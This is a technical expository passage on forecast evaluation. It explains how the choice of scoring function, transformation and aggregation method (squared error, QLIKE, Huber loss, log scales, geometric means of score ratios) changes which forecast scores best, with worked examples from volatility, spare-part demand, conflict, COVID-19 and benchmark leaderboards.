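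The choice of score matters for forecasts of financial volatility, which nobody observes directly. The target is usually v, the variance of an asset's return on a given day. A common proxy for v is the square of that day's return, which equals v on average if the expected return is zero. Researchers worried about the influence of a few extreme days often replaced squared error with absolute error or a proportional measure. Patton shows that this can lead them to select worse forecasts of v. He also proves that, under technical conditions, only Bregman functions always give forecasts the same expected ranking against the proxy as against v. Patton calls these functions "robust" to noise in the proxy, but warns that they are not necessarily robust to outliers.

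Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, calculate how far the best forecast under each measure is from the true variance. The table gives each forecast as a multiple of the true variance. The second and third columns use the sum of squared returns over 78 five-minute intervals as the proxy. Prices move smoothly with constant volatility in the first two columns and follow a model with jump-like extremes in the third.

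| Scoring function | Daily squared return | Five-minute returns | Five-minute returns, extreme movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared log ratio | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-relative error | 2.36 | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| Squared forecast-relative error | 3.00 | 1.03 | 6.70 |

Absolute error gives 0.45 in the first column because the median of a squared normal return is 0.45 times its mean. The bias almost disappears with a precise proxy, but reappears when price movements are extreme.

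Patton and Sheppard also measured how often each loss function in Patton's family detects that one variance forecast is better than another. They simulated returns with changing volatility and gave one forecaster the right model and the other a model with the wrong persistence, so that volatility faded too quickly or too slowly. In three of the four combinations of proxy and sample size they plotted, QLIKE detected the difference most often. Detection rates were much lower for loss functions with a high index b, such as squared error.

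Heavy tails help to explain this. A Diebold–Mariano test that uses squared error and squared returns requires returns to have finite moments slightly beyond the eighth, and many real returns do not. A few turbulent days also dominate the average squared error. Patton and Sheppard expect functions with an index of 2 or more to do even worse on real data, because the returns they simulated had milder extremes than those of most assets.

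Two scores that both target the arithmetic mean can rank the same forecasts differently. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's daily return on 2,500 trading days up to 2003. One was the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gives recent days more weight. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics scored better, and the difference was significant at the 5% level with all three variance proxies based on intraday returns. Under squared error, the 60-day average scored better, though not significantly. The two scores can disagree because neither forecast equals the true variance.

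### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can check all the Bregman functions at once. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that each is a weighted average of simple scores, one for each possible threshold θ. Each simple score is |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome y, and zero otherwise.

The elementary score can be interpreted as an investor's loss from relying on a forecast. The investor can pay θ now to receive y later, and invests only when the forecast x is above θ. If θ lies between x and y, the investor makes the wrong decision and loses |y − θ| compared with someone who knew the outcome. Scores in Patton's family weight each threshold θ by θ^(b−2). Squared error weights all thresholds equally, the Poisson deviance weights them by 1/θ and QLIKE by 1/θ², so QLIKE gives the most relative weight to small investments.

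A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every Bregman function. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the function chosen. The evaluator does not have to check every θ, because the difference between the curves is piecewise linear and can bend or jump only at the forecast values.

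The investors who use the forecasts 150 and 1,000 make different decisions only when θ is between those numbers. For an outcome y, the penalty for 150 minus the penalty for 1,000 is then y − θ, so the average difference is ȳ − θ, where ȳ is the mean outcome. In the correct sample, ȳ is 151.7, so 150 does slightly worse for θ from 150 to 151.7 and better from 151.7 to 1,000. After the clerk's error, ȳ is 5,652, so 1,000 does better for every θ between the forecasts. The diagram can therefore show whether a ranking holds across the whole family, but not whether it depends on one outcome.

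Ehm and colleagues used the diagram to compare inflation forecasts from two American surveys over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The survey of professional forecasters did better at low thresholds, and the Michigan survey of consumers did better at high ones, possibly because consumers better predicted a run of high inflation up to 1992. The 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. The bands come from Diebold–Mariano tests, so heavy tails can distort them too.

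The curves need not cross. If two forecasters both use their information perfectly and one has all the other's information and more, the better-informed forecaster does at least as well under every Bregman function. The functions can rank forecasters differently when the forecasters make mistakes or each know something the other doesn't, as is normal.

### What the remedies do to the target

Evaluators who want to limit the effect of extreme outcomes can delete them, cap the penalties or use a scoring function that grows more slowly. Each remedy also changes the best forecast. For the example distribution, the best forecasts are:

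| Scoring rule | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 164.9 |
| Squared error without the highest 1% of outcomes | 151.2 |
| Squared error without the highest 5% of outcomes | 128.5 |
| Squared error, capped for errors above 1,000 | 153.8 |
| Squared error, capped for errors above 100 | 76.9 |
| Huber loss with threshold 1,000 | 161.0 |
| Huber loss with threshold 100 | 115.0 |

Gneiting's theorem on weights, which gave the best forecast under percentage error, also gives the effect of deleting outcomes above a cut-off. Deletion gives these outcomes a weight of zero, so the target becomes the mean of the remaining distribution. This favours methods that forecast too low. If the evaluator instead deletes the periods with the largest errors, the weight also depends on the forecast, so the theorem no longer applies.

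When errors are capped, moving a forecast closer to an outcome doesn't improve the score if the error stays above the cap. The best forecast is then the mean of the outcomes within the cap's distance of it. If the distribution is skewed and the cap is tight, these outcomes come mainly from the crowded lower part of the distribution, so the best forecast can fall below the median, as it does in the table.

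Another approach is to change how volatility is measured. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) keeps squared error and QLIKE but replaces the usual proxy with one that is less sensitive to extreme returns. The forecasting target stays the same only if the new proxy's average is close to the true variance, so any limit on large returns has to loosen as the sample grows, as it does in the form of Winsorising that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse.

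Huber loss, the penalty that Huber's estimation method minimises, is a compromise between squared and absolute error:

- (x − y)²/2 if the error is at most a;
- a|x − y| − a²/2 if the error is larger.

Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, studies Huber loss as a scoring function and calls its best forecast the Huber mean. The errors of this forecast average zero once each is limited to the range from −a to a, where a is the threshold. The Huber mean usually lies between the median and the arithmetic mean. The penalties of two forecasts x₁ < x₂ can never differ by more than a(x₂ − x₁), so one extreme outcome has a limited effect on a ranking. With a threshold of 100, the forecast of 150 still beats 1,000 after the clerk's error.

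The Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts after its staff stated two preferences. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because the public would see misses of 9°C and 8°C as about equally bad. Absolute error satisfies only the second preference, and squared error only the first. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C satisfies both.

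Taggart also interprets the Huber mean as the right number for an investor whose profits and losses are both capped at a. A company that must pay its costs in full has no such cap, and if it budgeted 115 for each of many projects from the example distribution, it would fall about 30% short.

The Huber threshold is in the units of the outcome, so a single threshold can have very different effects on small and large quantities. Suppose a company has small projects with a median cost of 10 and large ones with a median of 1,000, both lognormal with σ = 1, and uses a threshold of 100 for all of them. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 16.1 for a small project, close to the mean of 16.5. For a large project it is 1,002, almost the median and far below the mean of 1,649. If Huber loss is applied to the log of the ratio of forecast to outcome instead, the threshold becomes a factor, and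 the best forecast of a lognormal cost is the median for both sizes.

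## Zeros and very small values

Many skewed quantities are sometimes exactly zero, such as monthly sales of a spare part or conflict deaths in a country. A single zero makes some averages and error measures useless.

Adding a tenth value of 0 to the example sample lowers the arithmetic mean from 151.7 to 136.5 and the median from 100 to 90. The geometric mean falls from 100 to 0 because one factor in the product is now zero, which is the extreme case of its sensitivity to low outliers. The median becomes zero only when more than half of the outcomes are zero.

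Error measures differ in the same way. For a positive forecast x and an outcome of zero, the penalties are:

| Error measure | Penalty when y = 0 |
|---|---|
| Squared error | x² |
| Absolute error | x |
| Half the Poisson deviance | x |
| Forecast-relative error | 100% |
| Symmetric percentage error | 200% |
| Percentage error, squared log ratio, QLIKE | no finite value |

When the actual value is zero, the symmetric percentage error is 200% whether the forecast is 0.01 or 1,000. The only exception is a forecast of exactly zero, which evaluators usually count as perfect. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that the measure therefore forces methods to predict actual zeros. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* criticises the measures used in well-known forecasting competitions for giving infinite or undefined values in common situations. It proposes dividing each error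 by the average absolute error, on past data, of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value.

### Why a forecast of zero can win

Demand is intermittent when there is none in many periods. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, give the example of a part with no demand in nine months out of ten and a demand of 10 in the other. Mean demand is 1 a month. Always forecasting 1 gives an average absolute error of 1.8, while always forecasting 0 gives an average absolute error of 1.

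A zero forecast had a lower average absolute error than five standard methods in a comparison on 5,000 spare parts of the British Royal Air Force, which had about one demand a year on average. Its error was 1.58, and the other methods had errors of 2.90 to 4.21. It also had the lowest root mean squared error, 5.86 compared with 6.00 to 6.78.

The median demand for these parts is zero, so a zero forecast should win on absolute error. On squared error, the forecast of 1 beats zero in the ten-month example (3.0 against 3.16 after taking the square root). But the zero forecast probably won on squared error for these parts because the methods estimated the mean badly from so few demands.

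Teunter and Duncan concluded that errors per period are the wrong test for demand data with many zeros. They instead used each method to set stock levels and checked how closely the resulting service level matched its target. Croston's method, which forecasts the size of demands and the interval between them separately and divides the size by the interval, clearly beat moving averages and exponential smoothing.

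*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) shows that squared error can still identify good forecasts of the mean. The researchers simulated demand that occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units when it does. They tested simple forecasts and TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google pretrained on a large collection of other series. TimesFM-3's standard point forecast is the median, but it also gives nine quantiles, which the researchers averaged to approximate the mean. They scaled the errors by those of a naive forecast. The ranges cover histories of 24 to 200 periods.

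| Forecast | Scaled absolute error | Scaled root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |

Switching TimesFM-3 from the median to the average of its quantiles moves its scores on both measures from close to those of the zero forecast to close to those of the historical mean. The model's information is the same in both rows. The true mean is 1.5, and forecasting it gives a theoretical absolute error 40% higher than forecasting zero, which is close to the gap in the table.

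A forecasting method with low absolute error can still give poor service. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 methods on a logistics company's spare parts, where 70% of monthly demands were zero. They applied one stocking rule to every method and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part was available. The correlation between the accuracy and service rankings was −0.555. Stock based on the model TimesFM filled 54% of orders, while stock based on Croston's method filled 86% but required almost four times as much inventory.

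Part of this reversal comes from the shared stocking rule, because higher forecasts automatically lead to more stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety stock that minimised its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On retail data with few zeros, a similar test gave a positive correlation of 0.36.

### Adding a constant before taking logarithms

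A common way to keep the log scale is to add a constant c to every value. The evaluator or modeller then minimises

(ln(x + c) − ln(y + c))².

The best value of ln(x + c) is E[ln(y + c)], so the best forecast is

x = exp(E[ln(y + c)]) − c.

This target is another quasilinear mean that depends on c, and it approaches the geometric mean as c shrinks to zero. When c is large compared with the outcomes, ln(y + c) is almost linear in y, and the target is approximately E[y] − Var(y)/(2c), which approaches the arithmetic mean as c grows.

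Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 otherwise. Its arithmetic mean is 40, and its median and geometric mean are both 0. The target is c^0.6 × (100 + c)^0.4 − c:

| Constant c | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 38.9 |

The usual choice, c = 1, gives a forecast that is neither typical of the outcomes nor right on average. It is harmless when every outcome is far above 1. In the original example sample, it moves the target only from 100 to 100.5. Adding a tenth value, 0, to the sample makes the target 63 with c = 1 and 40 with c = 0.01.

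The constant also makes the target depend on the unit of measurement. If the outcome of 100 is in dollars, a modeller who switches to cents and still adds 1 is using c = 0.01 in dollars, and the best forecast falls from $5.30 to $0.39.

If the error measure is the absolute difference between ln(x + c) and ln(y + c), the median is the best forecast for every c, as it is for the absolute log ratio. The choice of c changes only how much each forecast counts in an average.

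### Estimated effects that depend on the unit

*Logs with zeros* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the same problem affects estimates of how a treatment changes an outcome y. Researchers often average ln(1 + y), or the similar inverse hyperbolic sine, in treated and untreated groups and read the difference as a percentage effect. If the treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is zero, the difference can be any size, depending on the unit of y. Multiplying y by a large factor a changes the difference by about ln(a) times the change in the share of people with a positive outcome.

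Their main example is a South African trial that gave job seekers certified results of skills tests. The original researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine of weekly hours worked and reported the estimated effect of 0.201 as a 20% increase in hours. The estimate is 0.417 with yearly hours and 0.031 with hours as a fraction of a full-time job. The treatment raised the share of people in work by 5.5 percentage points, and a year has 52 weeks, so the rule predicts that the yearly estimate will exceed the weekly one by 0.055 × ln 52 = 0.22. The actual difference is 0.216.

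Chen and Roth also re-estimated ten results from the *American Economic Review*. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed five of the estimates by more than 100%. The three that changed by less than 10% were for treatments that barely affected the share of zeros.

No other transformation can solve the problem. Chen and Roth prove that, when outcomes can be zero, no measure of a treatment's effect can at once be an average of the effects on individuals, stay the same when the unit changes, and be calculated from the two groups' outcomes without further assumptions. The percentage effect on someone who goes from zero hours to 20 is undefined, so a researcher must choose a value for that change to include the person in an average.

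They suggest several alternatives, depending on the purpose:

- **Compare arithmetic means.** Average weekly hours were 9.84 with certification and 8.85 without it, an increase of 11% in any unit. Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood gives the same figure and can also adjust for people's characteristics, which raises it to 15%.
- **Choose a value for zero openly.** In a study of bribes to customs officers, the effect of a tariff cut on ln(1 + bribe) was −3.7 with bribes in Mozambican meticais and −0.11 in thousands of dollars. Counting "no bribe" as equal to the smallest recorded bribe gives −2.5. Counting it as three log units lower gives −3.9, close to the original estimate. The original unit had therefore treated paying nothing as roughly a 20-fold reduction from the smallest bribe.
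- **Estimate whether and how much separately.** This shows if a treatment brings people into work or lengthens the hours of those who would have worked anyway. But nobody observes which treated people would have worked without the certificate. For people who would have worked either way, the data allow any effect from 6.7 fewer to 2.8 more hours a week, even assuming that certification puts nobody out of work.

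Forecasters can use the separate approach more easily, because they need only the outcome's distribution and not its cause:

E[y] = P(y > 0) × E[y | y > 0].

An outcome that is 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has an arithmetic mean of 0.4 × 100 = 40. The forecast of the positive part must also be an arithmetic mean. If positive outcomes follow the example distribution, the correct forecast is 0.4 × 164.9 = 66. A log-scale model for the positive part gives 0.4 × 100 = 40 unless the forecaster corrects for retransformation bias.

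A forecaster who uses a two-part model still has to choose a target. Chin and colleagues set stock at the 70% quantile of such a model's predictive distribution. This meant stocking none of 61% of the parts, because the model gave zero demand a probability of at least 70% for those parts.

### Forecasts of conflict deaths

The ViEWS prediction competition asked researchers to forecast changes in monthly deaths from armed conflict in Africa. The outcome was

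ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the latest known month + 1).

On this scale, a rise from 0 deaths to 1 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 201. It makes escalation positive and de-escalation negative, and it keeps the largest wars from dominating the scores. However, the competition announced squared error as its measure, so the best forecast is based on the mean of ln(deaths + 1) rather than the mean number of deaths. For a country with a 60% chance of no deaths and a 40% chance of 100, that corresponds to 5.3 deaths, although the expected number is 40.

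The organisers later added a score called TADDA to reward forecasts that got the direction of change right. It is the absolute error plus a penalty when the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048 (changes of about 5%). The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. A forecast of no change beat every entry on this score. The scoring committee therefore objected that TADDA would favour models that predicted almost no change, and relied mainly on squared error.

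*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains the result by working out the best forecast under TADDA. If the forecaster is unsure of the direction, the best forecast is the median. If they are only slightly more than 50% sure of a rise above the band, it is the band's edge, 0.048. Only greater confidence justifies a higher forecast, and even then the best forecast is usually below the median. In the paper's example, the predictive distribution has a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, but the best forecast is 0.060. A forecast of zero has a lower expected penalty than the mean (0.216 against 0.219), even though the forecaster's distribution is exactly right.

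They tested the explanation on country-level data for 2017 to 2019, in which 72% of the log changes were exactly zero. Their simple model treats the death counts of the last nine months as equally likely to recur. From this distribution they calculated one forecast for squared error and another for TADDA, and compared both with the competition's combined forecast. The table averages the results over forecasts two to seven months ahead.

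| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, best forecast for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| ViEWS combined forecast | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The no-change forecast is by far the worst on squared error, but on TADDA it beats both forecasts of the mean. The simple model beats it on TADDA only when its forecast is designed for that score, and then by 3%. The committee's statement that no model could beat the no-change forecast was therefore too strong, but its worry about near-zero forecasts was justified, because 79% of the forecasts designed for TADDA were exactly zero.

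Bracher and colleagues recommend using a standard measure of error for the size of the change and separately scoring the predicted probability of an increase. Better still, competitions could collect whole predictive distributions, so nobody has to choose one summary in advance.

### Epidemic forecasts on transformed scales

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecast distributions, with teams submitting 23 quantiles each week for future cases and deaths in 32 countries. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) scored seven models' forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022, both in original units and after applying ln(y + 1) to forecasts and outcomes. They used the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss over the quantiles. Applying ln(y + 1) to the median or any other quantile of y gives the same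 quantile of ln(y + 1), so the transformation changes how much each country and week counts but not which quantiles are best to submit.

According to Bosse and colleagues, the log-scale error approximates a relative error, which is easier to compare between countries. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* uses the log-scale score for COVID-19 in England for the same reason. Bosse and colleagues add that the log-scale error measures how well a model predicts exponential growth. If a four-week forecast assumes weekly growth that is 0.1 too low on the log scale, its error in cases is two thirds of the error from assuming growth that is 0.1 too high, but both errors are 0.4 on the log scale.

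The transformation also stops large countries from dominating the average. In original units, the typical score rose almost in proportion to the forecast number of cases or deaths. After the log transformation, average scores for forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of only about 2, compared with more than 10 after a square-root transformation.

The losses come mainly from small numbers, because scores become unreliable when outcomes are zero or close to it, and places with few cases can receive too much weight. The constant c affects how much weight these places receive. With c = 0.001, the smallest countries counted most, while a constant ten times the median outcome gave almost the same weights as no transformation. Bosse and colleagues give the rule of thumb that c matters little for values more than five times as large as c. They also acknowledge the argument by Bracher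 and others (2021) that evaluators should give more weight to places with many cases because those matter most for public health.

Scoring on the log scale changed the rankings, because models were penalized less for overshooting a peak and more for missing the start of a new wave. ILM-EKF, which tended to overshoot, did better for cases, and the Hub's simple baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero. The Hub's combined forecast came first on both scales. The two scales mostly agreed on single forecasts, so the changes in ranking came largely from the weight each scale gave to different forecasts. The comparison used fairly clean data, since the researchers had removed about 13% of the observations, mostly flagged anomalies. They recommend log-scale scores as a supplement to scores in original units, not a replacement.

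## Averaging errors and ratios across many forecasts

After scoring each forecast, an evaluator must combine the penalties into one number. The previous sections used the arithmetic mean, which a single extreme outcome can dominate. Some evaluators instead report the median or geometric mean of the errors. Either choice changes which forecast is best, just as a different scoring function would.

### The median and geometric mean of absolute errors

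If the median absolute error of a forecast x is 60, half of the outcomes lie between x − 60 and x + 60. The forecast that minimizes this error is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the probability. For the example distribution, that interval runs from 12.9 to 105.2, so the best forecast is 59.0, with a median absolute error of 46. Forecasting the distribution's median of 100 gives an error of 60, and forecasting its arithmetic mean of 164.9 gives an error of 100. An evaluator who uses this measure to reward forecasts of the median would therefore prefer a forecast 41% below the median.

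In the example sample, the shortest interval that contains five of the nine values runs from 20 to 100, so the best forecast is its midpoint, 60. It would still be 60 if the four larger values were all 50,000.

The geometric mean of the absolute errors has a different flaw. If a forecast exactly matches one outcome, that error is zero, which makes the product of all the errors zero. In the example sample, forecasts of 500 and 20 both get a perfect score. Exact matches have probability zero in a continuous distribution, but near matches still have a large effect. For a lognormal distribution, the best forecast by this measure is e^(μ − σ²/2), which is also the harmonic mean.

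| How the evaluator combines absolute errors | Best forecast, example distribution | Best forecast, example sample |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 164.9 | 151.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 60.7 | any of the nine values |
| Median | 59.0 | 60 |

### Why consistency requires the arithmetic mean

Consistency is a property of the expected penalty, E[S(x, y)]. The arithmetic mean of many penalties approaches this expected value, while their median and geometric mean approach other quantities. For example, minimising the geometric mean of S is the same as minimising the expected value of ln S, which is a different scoring function with a different target. Similarly, the root mean square of the absolute errors targets the arithmetic mean of y, because it averages the squared errors. An increasing transformation applied after averaging, such as taking the square root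 of a mean squared error, does not change the ranking of forecasts.

The arithmetic mean also lets the best forecast for one product be found without regard to the forecasts for the others, because the average penalty is a sum with one term per case. This is not true of the median. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 60 stable products and 40 erratic ones, and the erratic products have the 40 largest errors. Multiplying those errors by ten leaves the median absolute error unchanged.

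### Median symmetric accuracy

In 2018 Morley and co-authors proposed the median symmetric accuracy for evaluating forecasts of space weather, where quantities vary by large factors. It starts from the absolute log ratio of each forecast to its outcome, takes the median, and converts the result into a percentage:

100 × (exp(median of |ln(x/y)|) − 1).

A value of 100% means that half the forecasts are within a factor of two of the outcome. Because the measure uses the median, a few extreme ratios cannot distort it.

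The best forecast is again the midpoint of the shortest interval containing half the probability, but on the log scale. The logarithms of a lognormal distribution are symmetric around a single peak, so this midpoint corresponds to the median, which is 100 in the example distribution. The measure therefore suits lognormal outcomes.

Median symmetric accuracy favors a forecast other than the median when the logarithms are skewed. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 100, the shortest interval on the log scale that contains half the waiting times runs from 43.6 to 191.8, and its midpoint on that scale is 91.4. That forecast has the best median symmetric accuracy, 110%, compared with 115% for the true median, 69.3 (lower is better). Morley and co-authors also proposed a measure of bias based on the median of the signed log ratio ln(x/y). This measure is zero when the forecast is the median,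 so by this measure the forecast of 91.4 is 32% too high.

### Short test periods

To compare forecasters over many series, the evaluator first averages the penalties within each series, then combines these averages across series. If each series has enough outcomes, its average is close to the expected penalty, and a forecaster who reports the right target does best on nearly every series. The median, the arithmetic mean and the win rate (the share of series on which a method beats its rivals) then all rank that forecaster first.

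These summaries can disagree when the series are short. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster uses that distribution, and the other assumes a standard deviation of 0.85 instead of 1. Both forecast the 99% quantile and are scored with the pinball loss on 100,000 test series. The arithmetic mean is the only summary that picks the correct forecaster at every series length.

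| Outcomes per series | Series on which the narrow forecaster wins | Median score, correct and narrow | Geometric mean of score ratios, narrow ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 0.047 and 0.042 | 0.934 |
| 28 | 58% | 0.048 and 0.045 | 1.024 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.050 and 0.054 | 1.061 |

The narrow forecaster's quantile is 1.98 and the correct one is 2.33. Most groups of four outcomes contain nothing above either number, and in those groups the lower forecast has the smaller error. The narrow forecaster has the larger error in the rare series with a large outcome, but a win rate doesn't reflect how much larger.

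Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in 30,490 series of daily product sales from the M5 retail competition. They compared the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows for larger spikes in demand and which specialists usually prefer for such data. For the 99.5% quantile, average ranks favoured the Poisson at every test length up to the maximum of 28 days, while the arithmetic mean of scaled scores favoured the negative binomial at every length with all three scaling factors. The true distribution of the sales is unknown, but for the 97.5% quantile the average ranks switched from the Poisson to the negative binomial once the test period was long enough.

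### Fleming and Wallace's argument

Errors on different series are often in different units, so evaluators cannot simply add them. Instead, they often divide a method's average error on each series by a benchmark method's average error on the same series. The resulting score ratio is below 1 when the method beats the benchmark.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, considered this problem for computers, whose speeds engineers report as ratios to a reference machine. They argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean is the right summary. Suppose two forecasting methods have these average errors:

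| | Series 1 | Series 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 160 |
| Method B | 20 | 100 |

With A as the benchmark, B's ratios are 2 and 0.625, and their arithmetic mean is 1.31, so A appears better. With B as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.5 and 1.6, and their arithmetic mean is 1.05, so B appears better. The errors are the same in both cases, but the benchmark determines how much weight each series gets, because dividing by a small error makes a series count for more.

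The geometric mean avoids the reversal. B's geometric mean ratio to A is 1.118 and A's ratio to B is 0.894, which is 1/1.118, so A is better in both cases. The ranking is the same whichever benchmark is used. If a and b are the two methods' errors on each series and c is the benchmark's error, dividing the geometric mean of a/c by the geometric mean of b/c gives the geometric mean of a/b, because the benchmark's errors cancel.

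The same property helps when there is no obvious benchmark. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) compares each forecaster of US cases and deaths with every other one and takes the geometric mean of the ratios of their weighted interval scores.

### Why totals can matter more

A method can have the lower geometric mean ratio and still have the larger total error. In the example, method A's errors add up to 170 and method B's to 120, although A's geometric mean ratio is 11% lower. If each unit of error costs a dollar, A costs $50 more. In the geometric mean, halving an error of 20 offsets doubling an error of 100, because every series has equal weight. Critics of Fleming and Wallace object on these grounds that a geometric mean of running times is not proportional to the time anyone spends waiting.

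The ratio of totals is a weighted arithmetic mean of the score ratios, with each series weighted in proportion to the benchmark's error on it. With B as the benchmark, the weights are 20/120 and 100/120, and 0.5 × 20/120 + 1.6 × 100/120 = 170/120. A ratio of totals does not depend on the benchmark either, but it requires errors that can sensibly be added, such as dollars or hours, so it cannot combine errors in degrees with errors in passengers.

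When the units differ, an evaluator can divide each series' errors by a naive forecast's average error on past data, as in the previous section. This scale is fixed before the outcomes are known, so it changes the weight of each series but not the best forecast for it. Corani and colleagues recommend the arithmetic mean of such scaled scores. A score ratio instead divides the method's error by the benchmark's error on the same outcomes, so its denominator is not fixed in advance.

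### Relative errors for single forecasts

The dependence on the outcomes is most harmful when the evaluator calculates a ratio for each forecast instead of each series. If b is the benchmark's forecast, the relative absolute error is |x − y|/|b − y|. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains that such measures adjust for how hard each series is to predict, but that an extremely good benchmark forecast exaggerates the other method's error.

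Suppose a method's error is 10 on each of ten forecasts, while the benchmark's is 20 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth. Nine of the ratios are 0.5 and one is 1,000, so their arithmetic mean is about 100. If outcomes can fall arbitrarily close to the benchmark forecast b, every other forecast has an infinite expected relative error. Copying the benchmark always gives a ratio of 1, so it is the best strategy under this measure, whatever the forecaster knows.

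The geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE) averages the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of very large ones. It is still undefined when the benchmark's forecast is exactly right. In the example the GMRAE is 1.07, so the method still appears 7% worse than a benchmark that it beats nine times out of ten.

The forecast that minimises GMRAE also minimises the geometric mean of the absolute errors, whichever benchmark the evaluator chooses, because the logarithm of each ratio is ln|x − y| − ln|b − y| and the second term does not depend on x. For the example distribution, this forecast is 60.7.

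Davydenko and Fildes proposed a remedy in 2013, the average relative mean absolute error. The evaluator calculates it in three steps:

1. For each series, take the arithmetic mean of the method's absolute errors and of the benchmark's.
2. Divide the first by the second to get the series' score ratio.
3. Take the geometric mean of the ratios, giving each series a weight equal to its number of forecasts.

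If the ten forecasts above belong to one series, the method's average error is 10 and the benchmark's is 18, so the ratio is 0.56. A single unusually accurate benchmark forecast no longer distorts the ratio. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) applies this measure, and a version with squared errors, to 525 series.

The forecast that scores best on this measure depends on the number of forecasts per series. With one forecast per series, the measure is identical to GMRAE, and the best forecast for the example distribution is 60.7. As the number of forecasts per series grows, each average approaches the expected absolute error and the best forecast approaches the median, 100. Under the squared version, the best forecast approaches the arithmetic mean in the same way. Evaluators therefore need long test periods if the forecasts they asked for are to score best.

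### How forecasting benchmarks combine results

Since about 2024, researchers have built large collections of forecasting tasks, called benchmarks, to compare time-series foundation models, which are trained on many series and can forecast new ones without further training. Most of these benchmarks now use geometric means of score ratios.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) combine results from 100 tasks in *fev-bench*. For each task, they take the arithmetic mean of the scaled errors, which are absolute errors for point forecasts and pinball losses at the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% for probabilistic forecasts. They divide this mean by the mean for a seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 because one extreme task could otherwise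 dominate the score. Even with these limits, moving a single task from a ratio of 1 to 0.01 cuts the geometric mean by 4.5%. They acknowledge that the ranking is independent of the baseline only when no ratio reaches a limit.

They also report an average win rate, and the two summaries sometimes rank methods differently. On probabilistic forecasts, an ensemble of statistical methods won 45.5% of comparisons and the decision-tree method CatBoost won 34.4%, but CatBoost had the higher skill score, 23.0% against 20.7%. Chronos-2, which several of the benchmark's authors also built, came first on both.

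Corani and colleagues criticise both the win rate and ratio-based skill scores because neither estimates the expected score. This objection is weaker for *fev-bench* than for comparisons of single series, because each task's error averages over many outcomes (tasks with fewer than ten series have up to 20 test periods) and the highest quantile is 90%, where large losses are more common than at 99%. The geometric mean still gives the same weight to equal percentage improvements on every task, however large the errors are.

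*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) mainly summarizes results by average rank across 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. It uses ranks so that no single dataset can skew the result. It ranks models by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the pinball loss over all quantiles. The leaderboard has since added geometric means. A function in its *utils.py* divides each model's scaled absolute error and CRPS by those of the seasonal naive method, then takes geometric means of the ratios and arithmetic means of the ranks. Since August 2025, users have been able to sort the leaderboard by ranks based on either scaled absolute error or CRPS.

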